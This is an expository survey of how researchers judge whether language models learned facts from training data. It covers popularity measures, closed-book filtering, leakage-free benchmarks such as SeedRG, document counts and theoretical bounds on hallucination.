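Many studies turn a popularity measure into a few bands. *Head-to-Tail* (2023), a benchmark of 18,171 questions, uses three. For each kind of subject, it sorts the subjects by popularity and adds up their scores from the top. The subjects that make up the first third of the total are the "head", those in the next third are the "torso", and all the rest are the "tail". (Other researchers make tiers from the frequency of names in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.)

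The bands differ enormously in size because attention is so unequal. By votes on the film site IMDb, the head has 767 titles, the torso 4,113 and the tail more than 7.5 million. Votes, book ratings and citations measure traffic, or how much attention people give a subject. For sources without such figures, *Head-to-Tail* measures density, such as the number of facts about a subject in DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. The tail is smaller by density, at 83% of DBpedia's entries compared with 99.9% of IMDb's titles, so the choice of measure alone moves many subjects from one band to another.

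The benchmark has the same number of questions about each band. The table gives the percentage that a March 2023 version of ChatGPT answered correctly, according to an LLM judge.

| Domain | Popularity measure | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Votes | 51.3 | 46.4 | 6.4 |
| Books | Ratings | 20.1 | 22.5 | 8.0 |
| Academic works and people | Citations, or works written | 5.9 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
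| General | Facts in DBpedia | 32.7 | 19.7 | 13.8 |

Accuracy falls from head to tail in every row, but the bands aren't comparable across rows. ChatGPT did slightly worse on the head of the academic domain than on the tail of the film domain. A highly cited article is well known only compared with other articles, and the academic questions may also be harder, since one type asks for the year of publication. A "head" label can therefore show that a corpus covers a subject well only in comparison with others in the same domain.

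A relation's popularity was a poor guide to whether models would answer correctly. When the researchers sorted the DBpedia questions by how many facts used each relation, ChatGPT correctly answered 18.6% of questions about the more common relations and 22.3% of those about the rarer ones, and other models showed no consistent pattern. One explanation in the paper is that databases tend to record unusual details only for famous subjects, so rare relations often involve popular subjects.

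A simpler scheme sets one threshold on the subject and treats everything below it as long-tail. In *TailNLG*, Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues (2026) base the threshold on the number of Wikidata statements about a subject. They took 20,000 entries in each category and set the threshold at the smallest number of statements that would put a subject among the roughly 20% of entries that hold 80% of all statements. London and Google are above the threshold, and the Turkish cartoonist Doğan Güzel is below it. They also required long-tail subjects to have a Wikipedia page in only one of English, Italian and Spanish.

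The 80% rule is a convention about how a database distributes its statements, and it doesn't depend on what a corpus contains or what a model knows. The alternative is to fit the threshold to a model's results, as Mallen and colleagues did when they used page views to decide when to retrieve. A fitted threshold suits that model better, but it marks where retrieval starts to help, which isn't the same as where coverage ends.

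### Perplexity of a bare name

Instead of counting readers or database entries, a researcher can check how well an open model predicts a subject's name. The usual measure is perplexity. If the name consists of the tokens x₁ … xₙ, its perplexity is

exp[ −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) ]

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model would be choosing among at each token. If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50.

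To estimate how frequent each name in their WildHallucinations benchmark was, Zhao and colleagues gave it to Llama-3-8B with no surrounding text and treated higher perplexity as a sign of a rarer name. Most names scored below 5,000, while the rarest reached about 10,000. Draetta and colleagues made the same calculation with several open models and found that their long-tail names generally had higher perplexity than their head names. This is some evidence that perplexity and the number of database statements track the same thing.

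The method assumes that the open model's training data resembles the closed model's, and that a name is predictable because it is common. The second assumption can fail when names differ in length. Suppose a famous name is a single token with a probability of 1 in 20,000, which gives it a perplexity of 20,000. Suppose an obscure name has five tokens, the first with the same probability and each of the others with a probability of 1 in 10. The model is 10,000 times less likely to produce the obscure name than the famous one, but the obscure name's perplexity is only about 46, because the formula averages over the tokens and the last four are easy to predict. Comparing only names with the same number of tokens would remove much of this error.

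Even with a better formula, perplexity measures only how well a model predicts the name. A model can predict the name "Tarnwick" easily and still be unable to answer any question about the footbridge there.

### Famous subjects with obscure facts

Which subjects count as rare often depends on the stand-in used. In *Think Before You Link*, Pengpun, Khanuja and Neubig (2026) compared 15 measures, including page views, article length, number of editors and number of Wikidata statements. They did this on a test where a model sees a passage and a picture and matches a name in the passage to the right Wikipedia title. They took the lowest 5% of subjects on each measure. On average, two of these groups had only 37% of their subjects in common, and some pairs had as little as 10%.

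The model under test did badly on all of these groups. On the subjects with the fewest page views, its accuracy was about 38 points below its overall score, and on those with the fewest Wikidata statements it was about 37 points below. These were largely different subjects, so each measure identifies some difficult cases and misses others. The task was matching names rather than recalling facts, and Pengpun and colleagues didn't count documents in a training corpus, so their results can't show which measure best tracks coverage.

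Even a perfect measure of a subject's popularity would not show how often people state a particular fact about it. *Head-to-Tail* includes a question about the sister college of Trinity College, Oxford. The college is famous, but its link with Churchill College, Cambridge, is much less well known, and ChatGPT answered "Cambridge University".

Kandpal and colleagues found that when fewer than five documents name both the subject and the answer, neither the number of documents naming the subject nor the number naming the answer predicts accuracy. Chance overlap may explain why these separate counts work better for famous names. If two names were scattered independently through a corpus of N documents, with one in A documents and the other in B, about AB/N documents would contain both. In a corpus of 100 million documents, two names with 100,000 documents each would share about 100 by chance.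 Two names with 1,000 documents each would share about 0.01, so if any document contains both, it is probably because somebody wrote about the connection. We can't tell from the separate counts whether such a document exists.

A subject's page views are a proxy for the number of documents that mention the subject, whether or not they also mention the answer. Page views therefore probably fail in the same range as that count, although Kandpal and colleagues tested only document counts.

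The worked example uses a real question from FACTS Parametric, a closed-book test from Google. The question is who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*, an American television series, and the answer is Tommy Morgan. The figures in the table are invented.

| Measure | Value | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly views of the series' Wikipedia page | 50,000 | Easy |
| Documents that name the series | 20,000 | Easy |
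| Documents that name the series and Morgan | 9 | Hard |

The subject of this question is popular by page views, so a system with a popularity threshold would probably answer it from memory. But if only a third of the nine shared documents answer the question, the proportion found in the hand check of TriviaQA, the fact appears in the corpus about three times.

Reversing the question changes its difficulty grade based on page views. If it asks which television theme Tommy Morgan played harmonica on, the subject becomes Morgan, whose page might have 300 views a month, so the same fact is now graded as hard. But the number of documents that name both Morgan and the theme is still nine, and the model has the same three statements to learn from.

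### Presuming that the model has read Wikipedia

FACTS Parametric requires every answer to be in Wikipedia, so Cheng and colleagues presume exposure for every question instead of estimating it from page views.

Cheng and colleagues began with questions on topics that interested many users and picked the least frequent of those topics, because the popular ones tend to be easy. Automatic filters kept questions with one short, stable answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro then answered each question using a search tool, and they kept the question only if a Wikipedia page among the results supported the answer. Next, five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) tried the question closed-book. If any of them matched Gemini's answer, they dropped the question. Three people then independently checked each remaining answer and looked for a Wikipedia page that confirmed it. The finished set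 has 2,104 questions, half of them private.

The Wikipedia rule guarantees that at least one public document states each fact, but not how many others do. The trial with five models selects for facts that are hard for models to learn or recall, and many of those probably appear in few documents. The *Rockford Files* question passed this trial, meaning that all five models missed it. That result fits the low document count in the invented example better than the high page views.

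Gemini 2.5 Pro grades every response three times, and the score is the average. The table shows some December 2025 results, in percent.

| Model | Correct | Declined to answer | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 1.4 | 77.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 1.9 | 64.5 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7 | 13.3 | 64.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.5 | 14.0 | 35.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.6 | 49.6 |

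Google DeepMind's launch announcement, *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), reports that the error rate fell 35% from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro. In March 2026, Mikhail Doroshenko reported in a newsletter that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 78.93% on FACTS Parametric. That model had also taken the lead on the average of all the FACTS tests.

The main score depends on how often a model guesses as well as on its knowledge. GPT-5 mini declined to answer two thirds of the questions, but when it answered, it was right more often than Claude 4.5 Opus. A low score may therefore reflect either less knowledge or less guessing, even if every model was trained on the relevant page.

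The failure of several models to answer a question is weak evidence that their training data lacks the fact. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered about three quarters of a set of questions that five other models had all failed. A richer training corpus may explain some of this, but every answer is in Wikipedia, which all of these models' developers very probably used.

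## Finding and making questions a model cannot answer from memory

Besides searching the corpus and measuring popularity, a third way to grade questions is to ask a model each one with no documents and keep those it fails to answer correctly. Cheng and colleagues used a five-model trial of this kind for FACTS Parametric. The method works even if the developer publishes nothing about the training data. However, the training data may still contain the answers to questions the model misses.

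### Keeping what the model misses

Researchers mostly use the method to build tests of retrieval. If a model already knows most of the answers, it can score about as well with a poor search engine as with a good one.

*Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track* (2026) describes a typical case, in which the organizers wanted simulated experts to answer only from their own documents. Because models sometimes answer from memory even when told not to, the organizers also removed every query that the base model answered correctly on its own. Where a collection had no reference answers, they removed a query if its relevant documents supported the model's unaided answer.

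*RECON* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over long texts, gave three models all 1,604 questions closed-book, told them to abstain unless they were confident, and removed the 190 questions that several of them got right. The paper also reports the models' closed-book scores on the remaining 1,414 questions, but warns that these are biased downward because the filter removed questions that the same models had answered correctly. A fair estimate of how many remaining questions can be answered from memory would need a model that wasn't used in the filtering.

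Running the model on the questions matters because language models are poor at predicting which ones can be answered closed-book, at least on a benchmark called OenoBench.

The result also depends on the number of tries, because a model usually picks its words partly at random. If it has a probability p of answering correctly on each independent try, the chance of at least one correct answer in n tries is

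1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the model gets a question right 30% of the time, the filter has a 30% chance of removing it after one try and a 66% chance after three. Suppose a tester has 1,000 questions: 500 the model never gets right, 300 it gets right 30% of the time, and 200 it gets right 90% of the time. A one-try filter keeps about 730 questions, and the model will answer 11% of those correctly when asked again. A three-try filter keeps about 603, and the model will answer 5% of those correctly.

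Extra tries also remove questions that the model answers correctly only by chance. On a multiple-choice test with eight options, a model that picks at random has a 33% chance of choosing the right option at least once in three tries.

Scores that count the best of several tries need the same care. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that the model MiniMax M2.5, without search tools, correctly answered 44.5% of the questions in BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, in at least one of four tries. Its average for a single try could be anywhere from about 14%, if every question was equally hard, to 44.5%, if it always got the same questions right.

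The prompt can also affect whether a model answers a question from memory. In *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?* (2026), Lin, Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-5 Nano answered 19.7% of one set of questions when asked directly and 33.5% when told to reason step by step. Both tests were closed-book, so the gain came from knowledge or reasoning that the model didn't use when asked directly.

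This kind of filter also raises the share of questions with wrong reference answers. If the reference answer is wrong, a model that knows the fact will be marked wrong, and the filter will keep the question. Suppose 5% of 1,000 reference answers are wrong and the model correctly answers 75% of the other questions. The filter keeps all 50 bad questions and about 238 good ones, so the share of bad questions rises from 5% to about 17%. A better model would raise that share further because the filter would remove more of the good questions.

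### How questions become known

The label "unknown" applies to one model at one date. Lin and colleagues show this by testing three Qwen models with different training cutoffs, closed-book, on questions about films and sports that other researchers wrote in March 2024.

| Model | Training data ends | Films | Sports | Sports, fast-changing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2023 | 24.4% | 16.2% | 3.8% |
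| Qwen2.5-72B | October 2023 | 34.3% | 23.8% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Mid-2024 | 43.9% | 32.7% | 27.4% |

The two older models named *Dune* as Denis Villeneuve's latest film, and the newest named *Dune: Part Two*. Some of the overall gain may come from generally better training. Lin and colleagues discount this because the models' rating on a public leaderboard rose only 6.7%, but the rating's zero point is arbitrary, so a percentage change in it means little. Scores on the fast-changing facts are better evidence, since they rose about sevenfold in a newer model with fewer than half as many parameters.

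This gradual loss of difficulty is called benchmark ageing. It can happen because later training data includes more text about the same facts, or because of contamination. *OKBench* (2025), which generates new tests on demand, cites contamination as a reason not to rely on a fixed set. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of MuSiQue, a 2021 dataset with questions designed to be unanswerable without the supplied text. Llama-3.3-70B now scores over 26% on it without that text, measured by word overlap with the reference answers.

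An old benchmark can hide large differences in search ability between systems. On BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 scored 73.0% with search tools and 44.5% without them, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 69.8% with tools and 20.4% without. Search added 28.5 points for MiniMax M2.5 and 49.4 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although their scores with tools were similar.

*WorldReasoner* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, filters questions separately for each model because models differ in when their training data ends. It excludes a question for a given model if the event was already under way before that model's cutoff, so the same question can count for one model and not for another. This is more awkward than using one fixed test, but whether a question can be answered from memory depends on the model.

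Reference answers can also go out of date. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, checked time-sensitive questions in five well-known datasets against the web in July 2025. The reference answer was out of date for 24% of those in Natural Questions and 64% of those in BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions. These figures are approximate because their automatic search was right about 90% of the time. For 24% of the time-sensitive questions in Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini gave a current answer that was marked wrong against the outdated reference answer. A filter that keeps the questions a model gets wrong would keep all of these and mislabel them as unknown to the model.

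### SeedRG: the same questions about invented things

Instead of looking for questions a model can't answer, a researcher can make them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, describe SeedRG, a program that takes an existing question with its supporting passages and replaces the names with invented ones. They judge a benchmark by two numbers:

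leakage error = accuracy with no documents

answerability = accuracy with the right documents − accuracy with no documents

A good retrieval benchmark has low knowledge leakage (also called leakage error) and high answerability, which means a model can answer its questions with the documents but not without them.

One of the original questions asks for the nationality of the lead singer of the Hurlingham Reggae Band. A model answered "Italian-Scottish" with no documents, which was correct. SeedRG changes such a question in four steps:

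1. A language model writes out the facts in the question and passages as triplets, such as (band, lead singer, person) and (person, nationality, Italian-Scottish). These form a graph, with things as points and relations as lines between them.
2. For each name, the model proposes a substitute of the same type that a language model is unlikely to know. The program makes the same substitutions in the question, the answer and the passages. Here the band becomes Mellow Vibes Harmony and the nationality becomes Galician-Welsh.
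3. The program extracts the graphs again and discards the new question unless they have the same structure as before. A question that needed two linked facts should still need two.
4. A model tries the new question three times with no passages. If any response contains the answer, the program rejects the question and tries other names.

Researchers can make the passages by swapping names in the original text or by writing new text based on the altered triplets. Each original question allows many substitutions, so they can produce a new set whenever the old one becomes outdated.

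Liu and colleagues tested three models on 74 questions from HotpotQA, 70 from WikiHop and 100 from QASC. HotpotQA and WikiHop questions require combining facts from several passages, and QASC has multiple-choice questions about school science. The table gives accuracy before and after the replacement.

| Model | Dataset | No documents | Reduction in leakage | Right documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
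| GPT-5 | HotpotQA | 50.0% → 1.4% | 97% | 83.8% → 43.2% |
| GPT-5 | WikiHop | 62.9% → 11.4% | 82% | 82.9% → 57.1% |
| GPT-5 | QASC | 75.0% → 14.0% | 81% | 93.0% → 85.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HotpotQA | 45.9% → 13.5% | 71% | 93.2% → 73.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | WikiHop | 38.6% → 12.9% | 67% | 92.9% → 78.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | QASC | 82.0% → 17.0% | 79% | 99.0% → 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | HotpotQA | 31.1% → 4.1% | 87% | 81.1% → 51.4% |
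| Gemini 2.5 Flash | WikiHop | 40.0% → 5.7% | 86% | 81.4% → 57.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | QASC | 77.0% → 16.0% | 79% | 98.0% → 92.0% |

The abstract says that SeedRG reduces leakage by at least 78%. That is true if you first average the three models' leakage, which gives reductions of 85%, 79% and 80% on the three datasets, but not for Claude alone on HotpotQA or WikiHop. One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues generated the questions with GPT-4o-mini. If that model also did the three-try check, the check removed the questions GPT-4o-mini could answer, and Claude may be better at guessing the rest.

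Some of the remaining leakage is guessing. QASC questions have eight options, so blind guessing would score 12.5%, and all three models scored between 14% and 17%. The samples are also small. GPT-5's 1.4% on HotpotQA is one correct answer out of 74 questions, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

Asking a model to write new questions worked less well. The prompt told the model to use different facts and to make the passages necessary for answering, but GPT-5 still answered 19% to 39% of the resulting questions with no documents. One of these questions asked for the nationality of the director of *Pan's Labyrinth*. Another was about a made-up guitarist in a made-up band called The Echoes, but a real band has that name, and GPT-5 named its guitarist.

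### Harder questions or broken ones?

Accuracy with the right documents, which is the sum of the two measures, fell in every row of the table. On HotpotQA, GPT-5's answerability rose from 33.8 to 41.8 points only because its score without documents fell. With the right documents, GPT-5 got 62 of the 74 original questions right and only 32 of the new ones.

Some fall is to be expected, because even with the documents, a model that misreads a passage may still remember the answer to an original question. But memory doesn't explain the whole fall on HotpotQA, because GPT-5 also did worse on the new questions when we count only those it couldn't answer without documents. There were 37 of these among the originals. It answered 62 originals with documents, and had answered 37 without them, so it must have answered at least 25 of the 37 it had missed, or 68%. Among the new questions there were 73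 it couldn't answer without documents, and with them it answered at most 32, or 44%. On WikiHop memory might explain the whole fall, since the same calculation gives at least 54% for the originals and between 52% and 65% for the new questions.

Invented names probably don't lower models' scores by themselves. For SynthWorlds, Gu and colleagues built two versions of a collection of more than 6,000 short documents, identical except that one used real names and the other invented ones. Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent, for instance, and Toronto became Metrovale. When the models had all the right documents mixed with some irrelevant ones, they did at least as well on the invented version as on the real one. Gu and colleagues think this is because the models had no memorized facts about the invented names to interfere with using the documents.

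The rewriting can still introduce errors. The program might change a name in the question but miss a nickname in the passage, or lose a fact when it writes new text from triplets. The graph check would catch some of these errors, but it compares the structure of the facts, and a passage with the right structure can still be ambiguous. The check also seems looser than its definition. Liu and colleagues require identical structure, yet report that properties such as the number of points and lines differ from the originals by up to 5%.

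But not all of GPT-5's failures can be due to broken questions. With the documents, Claude answered 54 of the new HotpotQA questions correctly, 22 more than GPT-5. Unless Claude was lucky, at least 22 of the 42 questions GPT-5 missed were answerable. The other 20 could be hard, broken or a mixture. A person could find out which in an afternoon by reading the 74 questions with their passages.

Until somebody does, it is safer to use SeedRG for comparing retrieval systems than for measuring how well models read, though the results for comparing systems are mixed. With GPT-5 on HotpotQA, four retrieval systems scored within 3 points of each other on the original questions and 18 points apart on the new ones, so replacing the names brought out differences. On WikiHop, the gap shrank from 19 points to 10 with GPT-5, and it also shrank with Claude and Gemini.

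### What invented facts leave out

An invented fact stays useful for testing for a long time because no ordinary web page repeats it. A model can learn it only by training on the benchmark, and the researcher can then generate new names. However, replacing real names with invented ones removes some of the normal connections between facts. If a program renames Florence but leaves the Arno in the passage, a well-informed reader will notice that the river runs through the wrong city. If the program also renames the river, the reader loses a legitimate clue.

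People and models use such clues all the time when they search. In one SynthWorlds task, a model had to get from one page to another by clicking links. When the pages had real names and the model could see only the links, GPT-5-mini's reasoning in 48% of steps mentioned things it hadn't seen on any page. A model might know, for instance, that Ghent is in Belgium and that its page probably leads towards Brussels, but a test with invented names can't measure how well models use such knowledge.

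Unfamiliar names can also be realistic, because a company's internal files are full of projects and people that don't appear in any public model's training data. Gu and colleagues found that their search system, which relied on a language model to index the documents, retrieved the right ones less often in the invented version. A benchmark built from famous subjects could therefore overstate how well such a system would work on private files.

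*LastingBench* (2025) keeps the question but changes the evidence to contradict what the model learned in training. Its program writes several false versions of the key passage and picks the one that makes the model assign the question the lowest probability. A correct answer then shows that the model followed the text, but not that it can judge sources well, since in real life a passage that contradicts everything a model has learned is often wrong.

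### Asking about what hasn't happened yet

Asking about events after a model's release also keeps the answers out of its training data. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2024) created UnseenQA for *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?* on April 13, 2024, after the release of all 26 models they tested. They wrote 20 templates and filled each in 150 ways to make 3,000 questions. Seven templates are about future events, such as a country's medals at the 2028 Olympics. The other 13 are about people who don't exist. The researchers assembled these people's names at random and checked whether the names appeared online.

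None of the questions had a correct answer when Zheng and colleagues wrote them, so the only score is the share of responses that give no information, such as "I don't know". UnseenQA therefore tests whether models decline to answer. It can't measure whether retrieval helps, because there is nothing to retrieve. Questions about future events can also go out of date quickly. One template is about who won bronze in various events at the 2024 Olympics in Paris, which were in the future for only a few months. A newer model that names the right athlete would lose marks under the original scheme. The questions about invented people should last much longer.

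By contrast, the 335 questions in LiveBrowseComp have answers that a searcher can find. Each question has at least one clue from the 90 days before the benchmark was built. The researchers drew on sources such as earthquake records and sports results, and left out events that received wide coverage. Checkers then looked for older pages with the same information and discarded a question if such pages could replace every recent one. All the models scored below 2% without tools, and with search they scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp. Human searchers needed about as much effort on both, so the new questions probably aren't much harder to research.

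However, a 90-day window is short, and the next generation of models may train on the same records. Outsiders also can't be sure where a model's knowledge ends. *A Survey on Transformer Context Extension* (2025) notes that using recent documents can't guarantee that a test doesn't overlap with undisclosed training data.

### Leaving the answer out of the datastore

A tester can control what a model retrieves even without controlling what it has learned. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) gave three commercial RAG systems the same datastore of 1,000 web documents, one for each of 1,000 factual questions. They then found that 18 of the documents didn't contain the answer. They kept these documents and used the 18 questions as "knowledge-gap canaries". A system that is supposed to answer only from its documents should decline all 18, so any answer counts as a violation,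 even a correct one.

With three repeats, each system had 54 trials. Google's Gemini system answered 53 of them, OpenAI's answered 12 and CustomGPT.ai's answered 9. Of Gemini's 53 answers, 33 were factually correct. The datastore did not cover these questions, but Gemini could evidently answer many of them from training, so ordinary accuracy scores would have given it credit for answers that broke the rules.

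The main contrast is large enough to hold despite the small sample, but the gap between OpenAI and CustomGPT.ai is only about one question. CustomGPT.ai employs Do Rosario and colleagues, as they disclose. They found afterwards that their company's system, unlike the other two, had never received the instruction to decline. Since it declined most often anyway, the omission probably worked against it. Repeating the whole test changed 1% to 3% of the per-question outcomes, far too few to explain Gemini's result.

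Unlike most questions, canaries can still test whether a system follows the rule even if a later model can answer all 18 from memory, because the answers will still be missing from the datastore. A violation will then be less likely to be an error and more likely to be a correct answer from memory. To find out whether a system would invent facts about private documents, a tester would need canaries whose answers are in neither the datastore nor the model's memory.

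### Building the corpus afresh

HybridRAG-Bench, built by Lin and colleagues, generates questions from new documents. A user chooses a subject and a range of dates, and the program collects matching papers from the preprint site arXiv. A language model turns the papers into a graph of facts, and the program picks a path through it, such as a method, the dataset it was tested on and the group that made the dataset. A language model then writes a question from the path and its supporting text, and a language model also removes questions that are unclear or that the evidence doesn't answer.

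The first edition has 2,869 questions on artificial intelligence, public policy and bioinformatics. Three people checked 100 questions from each field and judged 96% answerable and 92% of the reference answers correct. SeedRG has not been checked as well, but an 8% error rate still matters once a filter keeps only the questions that models miss.

Lin and colleagues' results only partly support their assumption that memory alone can't supply answers about the papers they chose from after the models' published cutoffs. Qwen2.5-72B, whose training data ended in October 2023, correctly answered 39.0% of the policy questions with no documents when told to reason step by step. Many of its correct answers were to counterfactual questions, which ask what would change if some detail were different. The model got 91.9% of those right, presumably because a cautious and sensible guess is often good enough.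 Without these questions, its score falls to about 27.5%.

Even on questions that need only one fact, the model scored between 25% and 32% across the three fields. New papers often repeat old information, such as who invented a method or what a dataset contains, so a fact in a recent document may not be recent. The date filter would work better with LiveBrowseComp's extra check, in which people look for an older page that gives the same answer.

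When models catch up with one edition, a researcher can run the program again on newer papers. The scores from the two editions won't be directly comparable, because the new papers may contain easier or harder facts. To measure progress, the researcher would have to run the older models on the new edition too, and some commercial models may no longer be available.

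## Why accuracy falls on rare facts

Once researchers have counted the documents relevant to each question, they can check whether a model does better on questions with more of them. In 2023 Kandpal and colleagues found that models were much more accurate on those questions. That finding has held up much better than their forecast that high accuracy on rare facts would take impossibly large models.

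### Accuracy by document count

Kandpal and colleagues gave each model four example questions with answers, followed by a question from TriviaQA, and graded the reply by exact match. They then grouped the questions by number of relevant documents (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on). BLOOM-176B, an open multilingual model with 176 billion parameters (weights), answered about 25% of the questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

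Accuracy rose 30 points over three tenfold increases in the number of relevant documents, or about 10 points per increase. At that rate, a fact with 10 documents would need 90 more to gain 10 points, and a fact with 1,000 would need 9,000 more. Model size also matters, even for the most common facts. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model, which has 560 million parameters.

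NanoKnow shows the same trend with a stricter count, which includes only documents that passed a check for whether they answer the question. Gu and colleagues found that the larger nanochat models' closed-book accuracy was more than twice as high on questions with 51 or more such documents as on questions with 1 to 5. The smallest size, d20, showed no such rise, and Gu and colleagues suggest that it lacks the capacity to memorize. But d20 got almost no covered questions right closed-book, so a trend could hardly have appeared.

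### Are the rare questions just harder?

To test whether rare questions are harder for reasons unrelated to training data, Kandpal and colleagues used questions from Natural Questions that five people had answered with the relevant text in front of them. They scored one person's answers against the other four's. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. Kandpal and colleagues think this is because rare questions tend to be simple and because obscure subjects have shorter Wikipedia articles.

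This makes it unlikely that the rare questions are confusing or badly worded. It doesn't show that the facts are easy to remember, because the people were reading rather than remembering.

Kandpal and colleagues ran a stronger test by changing the training data. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of web text. They then sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each band of document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions (about 30% of C4), and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but the two did about equally badly on questions that had few.

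The second model also had 30% fewer training steps, which made it slightly worse in general. Kandpal and colleagues tried to allow for this by looking only at questions whose documents they had deleted, but the shorter training would have lowered accuracy on those questions too. A third model, trained without a random 30% of C4, would have separated the two effects. The deletions probably still explain most of the loss on common facts, because it was much larger than the general loss.

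The deletions were also broad. Removing every document that names both Dante and Florence removes a lot of other text about Dante, and in the hand check of TriviaQA, only a third of the documents that named both the subject and the answer contained enough to answer the question. The experiment therefore shows that text about the subject and answer together matters, but not how much of the effect comes from sentences that state the fact. The first model already missed most of the questions about rare facts, so the direct causal evidence concerns common facts.

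### What happens to a rare fact in training

Badhe and colleagues trace the loss of rare facts through four stages. The first is the training signal. On average, the total push that a fact gives to the weights is proportional to its share of the training text:

expected update from fact f ∝ p(f)

A fact in 10,000 documents produces about a thousand times as many training updates as a fact in 10. Between those 10 documents, the model trains on a huge amount of other text that changes the same weights. Training also rewards generic guesses. If the occupation of a particular person in eighteenth-century France seldom appears in the corpus, the model can lower its average loss by giving "peasant" a high probability for everyone from that time and place.

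The second stage is storage. A model represents more features than its internal vectors have dimensions, so the features overlap. The overlap is least for frequent patterns and greatest for rare facts.

The other two stages can keep a model from stating a fact that its weights hold. Training after pre-training may teach the model to decline obscure questions. When a model samples its words at random, the usual methods first discard the least probable tokens, which may include the right answer. This effect is probably small on factual tests. If the right answer has a 3% chance of appearing, discarding it lowers expected accuracy on that question by 3 percentage points, and many tests take the most probable token, so discarding unlikely ones has no effect on them.

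### How many facts fit in a model

A model might also miss rare facts because it has run out of space. To measure the space, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people. Every detail was random, so the models couldn't guess it from anything else. Each person had one of 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 degree subjects and 263 employers, and the employer determined the city where the person worked. Leaving aside the name and pronoun, recording one person takes

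log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 47 bits

where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. By comparing the number of people a model had learned with its size, Allen-Zhu and Li found that models stored about 2 bits per parameter, provided that each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, storage fell to about 1 bit.

They also mixed in junk text, seven tokens for each useful one. For facts that appeared 100 times, this cut the capacity by a factor of 20. Adding a special token to the start of the useful text, much as a web address might mark a page from Wikipedia, reduced the loss to a factor of 2. The table applies these rates to a model with 7 billion parameters, and its last column is a calculation rather than an experimental result.

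| Training conditions | Bits per parameter | Biographies a 7-billion-parameter model could hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 appearances, no junk | 2 | 300 million |
| 100 appearances, no junk | 1 | 150 million |
| 100 appearances, with junk, useful text marked | 0.5 | 75 million |
| 100 appearances, with junk | 0.05 | 7 million |

Estimates differ by method. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites an estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter from Morris and colleagues and uses a range of 2 to 4. At 3.6 bits, the figure in the first row would be over 500 million.

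Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit in the 7-billion-parameter model at 2 bits per parameter. Limited capacity alone therefore can't explain why models of that size miss so much of Wikipedia. The larger obstacle seems to be too little repetition. Many real facts appear far fewer than 100 times in the training data, among text that is mostly about something else.

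### What facts seen once reveal about facts never seen

A mathematical result connects rare facts with made-up answers, usually called hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala first stated it in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended it to cover prompts and "I don't know" responses. In their example, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. Roughly,

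error rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections

The argument is about facts that models have never seen, not facts they saw once and forgot. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then the next such statement from the same source has about a 20% chance of being about someone whose birthday isn't in the corpus. This is the Good–Turing estimate, a statistical method for judging how much a sample has missed.

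A well-calibrated model, one whose probabilities match how often such statements occur, will give about 20% of its probability to birthdays outside the corpus. Nothing in the corpus shows which of those dates are right, and each person has 364 wrong dates, so nearly all of that 20% goes to errors. This would be true even if the model had perfectly memorized every birthday it saw once. In benchmark terms, the result concerns uncovered questions, whose answers are not in the training data, and the facts seen once help to estimate how many of those questions there are.

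As an example of this behavior, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. One answer could be read as a date in either March or July, another was in June and another was in January. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn.

The bound depends on several conditions:

- The facts must be arbitrary, like birthdays, so that no pattern helps the model to infer them.
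- There must be many more plausible wrong answers than right ones.
- The model must be well calibrated, which Kalai and colleagues argue is normal after pre-training but which later training can change.
- The proof assumes training data without errors. Real data has errors, which would be expected to raise the rate further.

A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. The bound allows this because such a model fits its training text very poorly, so the theorem doesn't imply that a finished chatbot must make things up.

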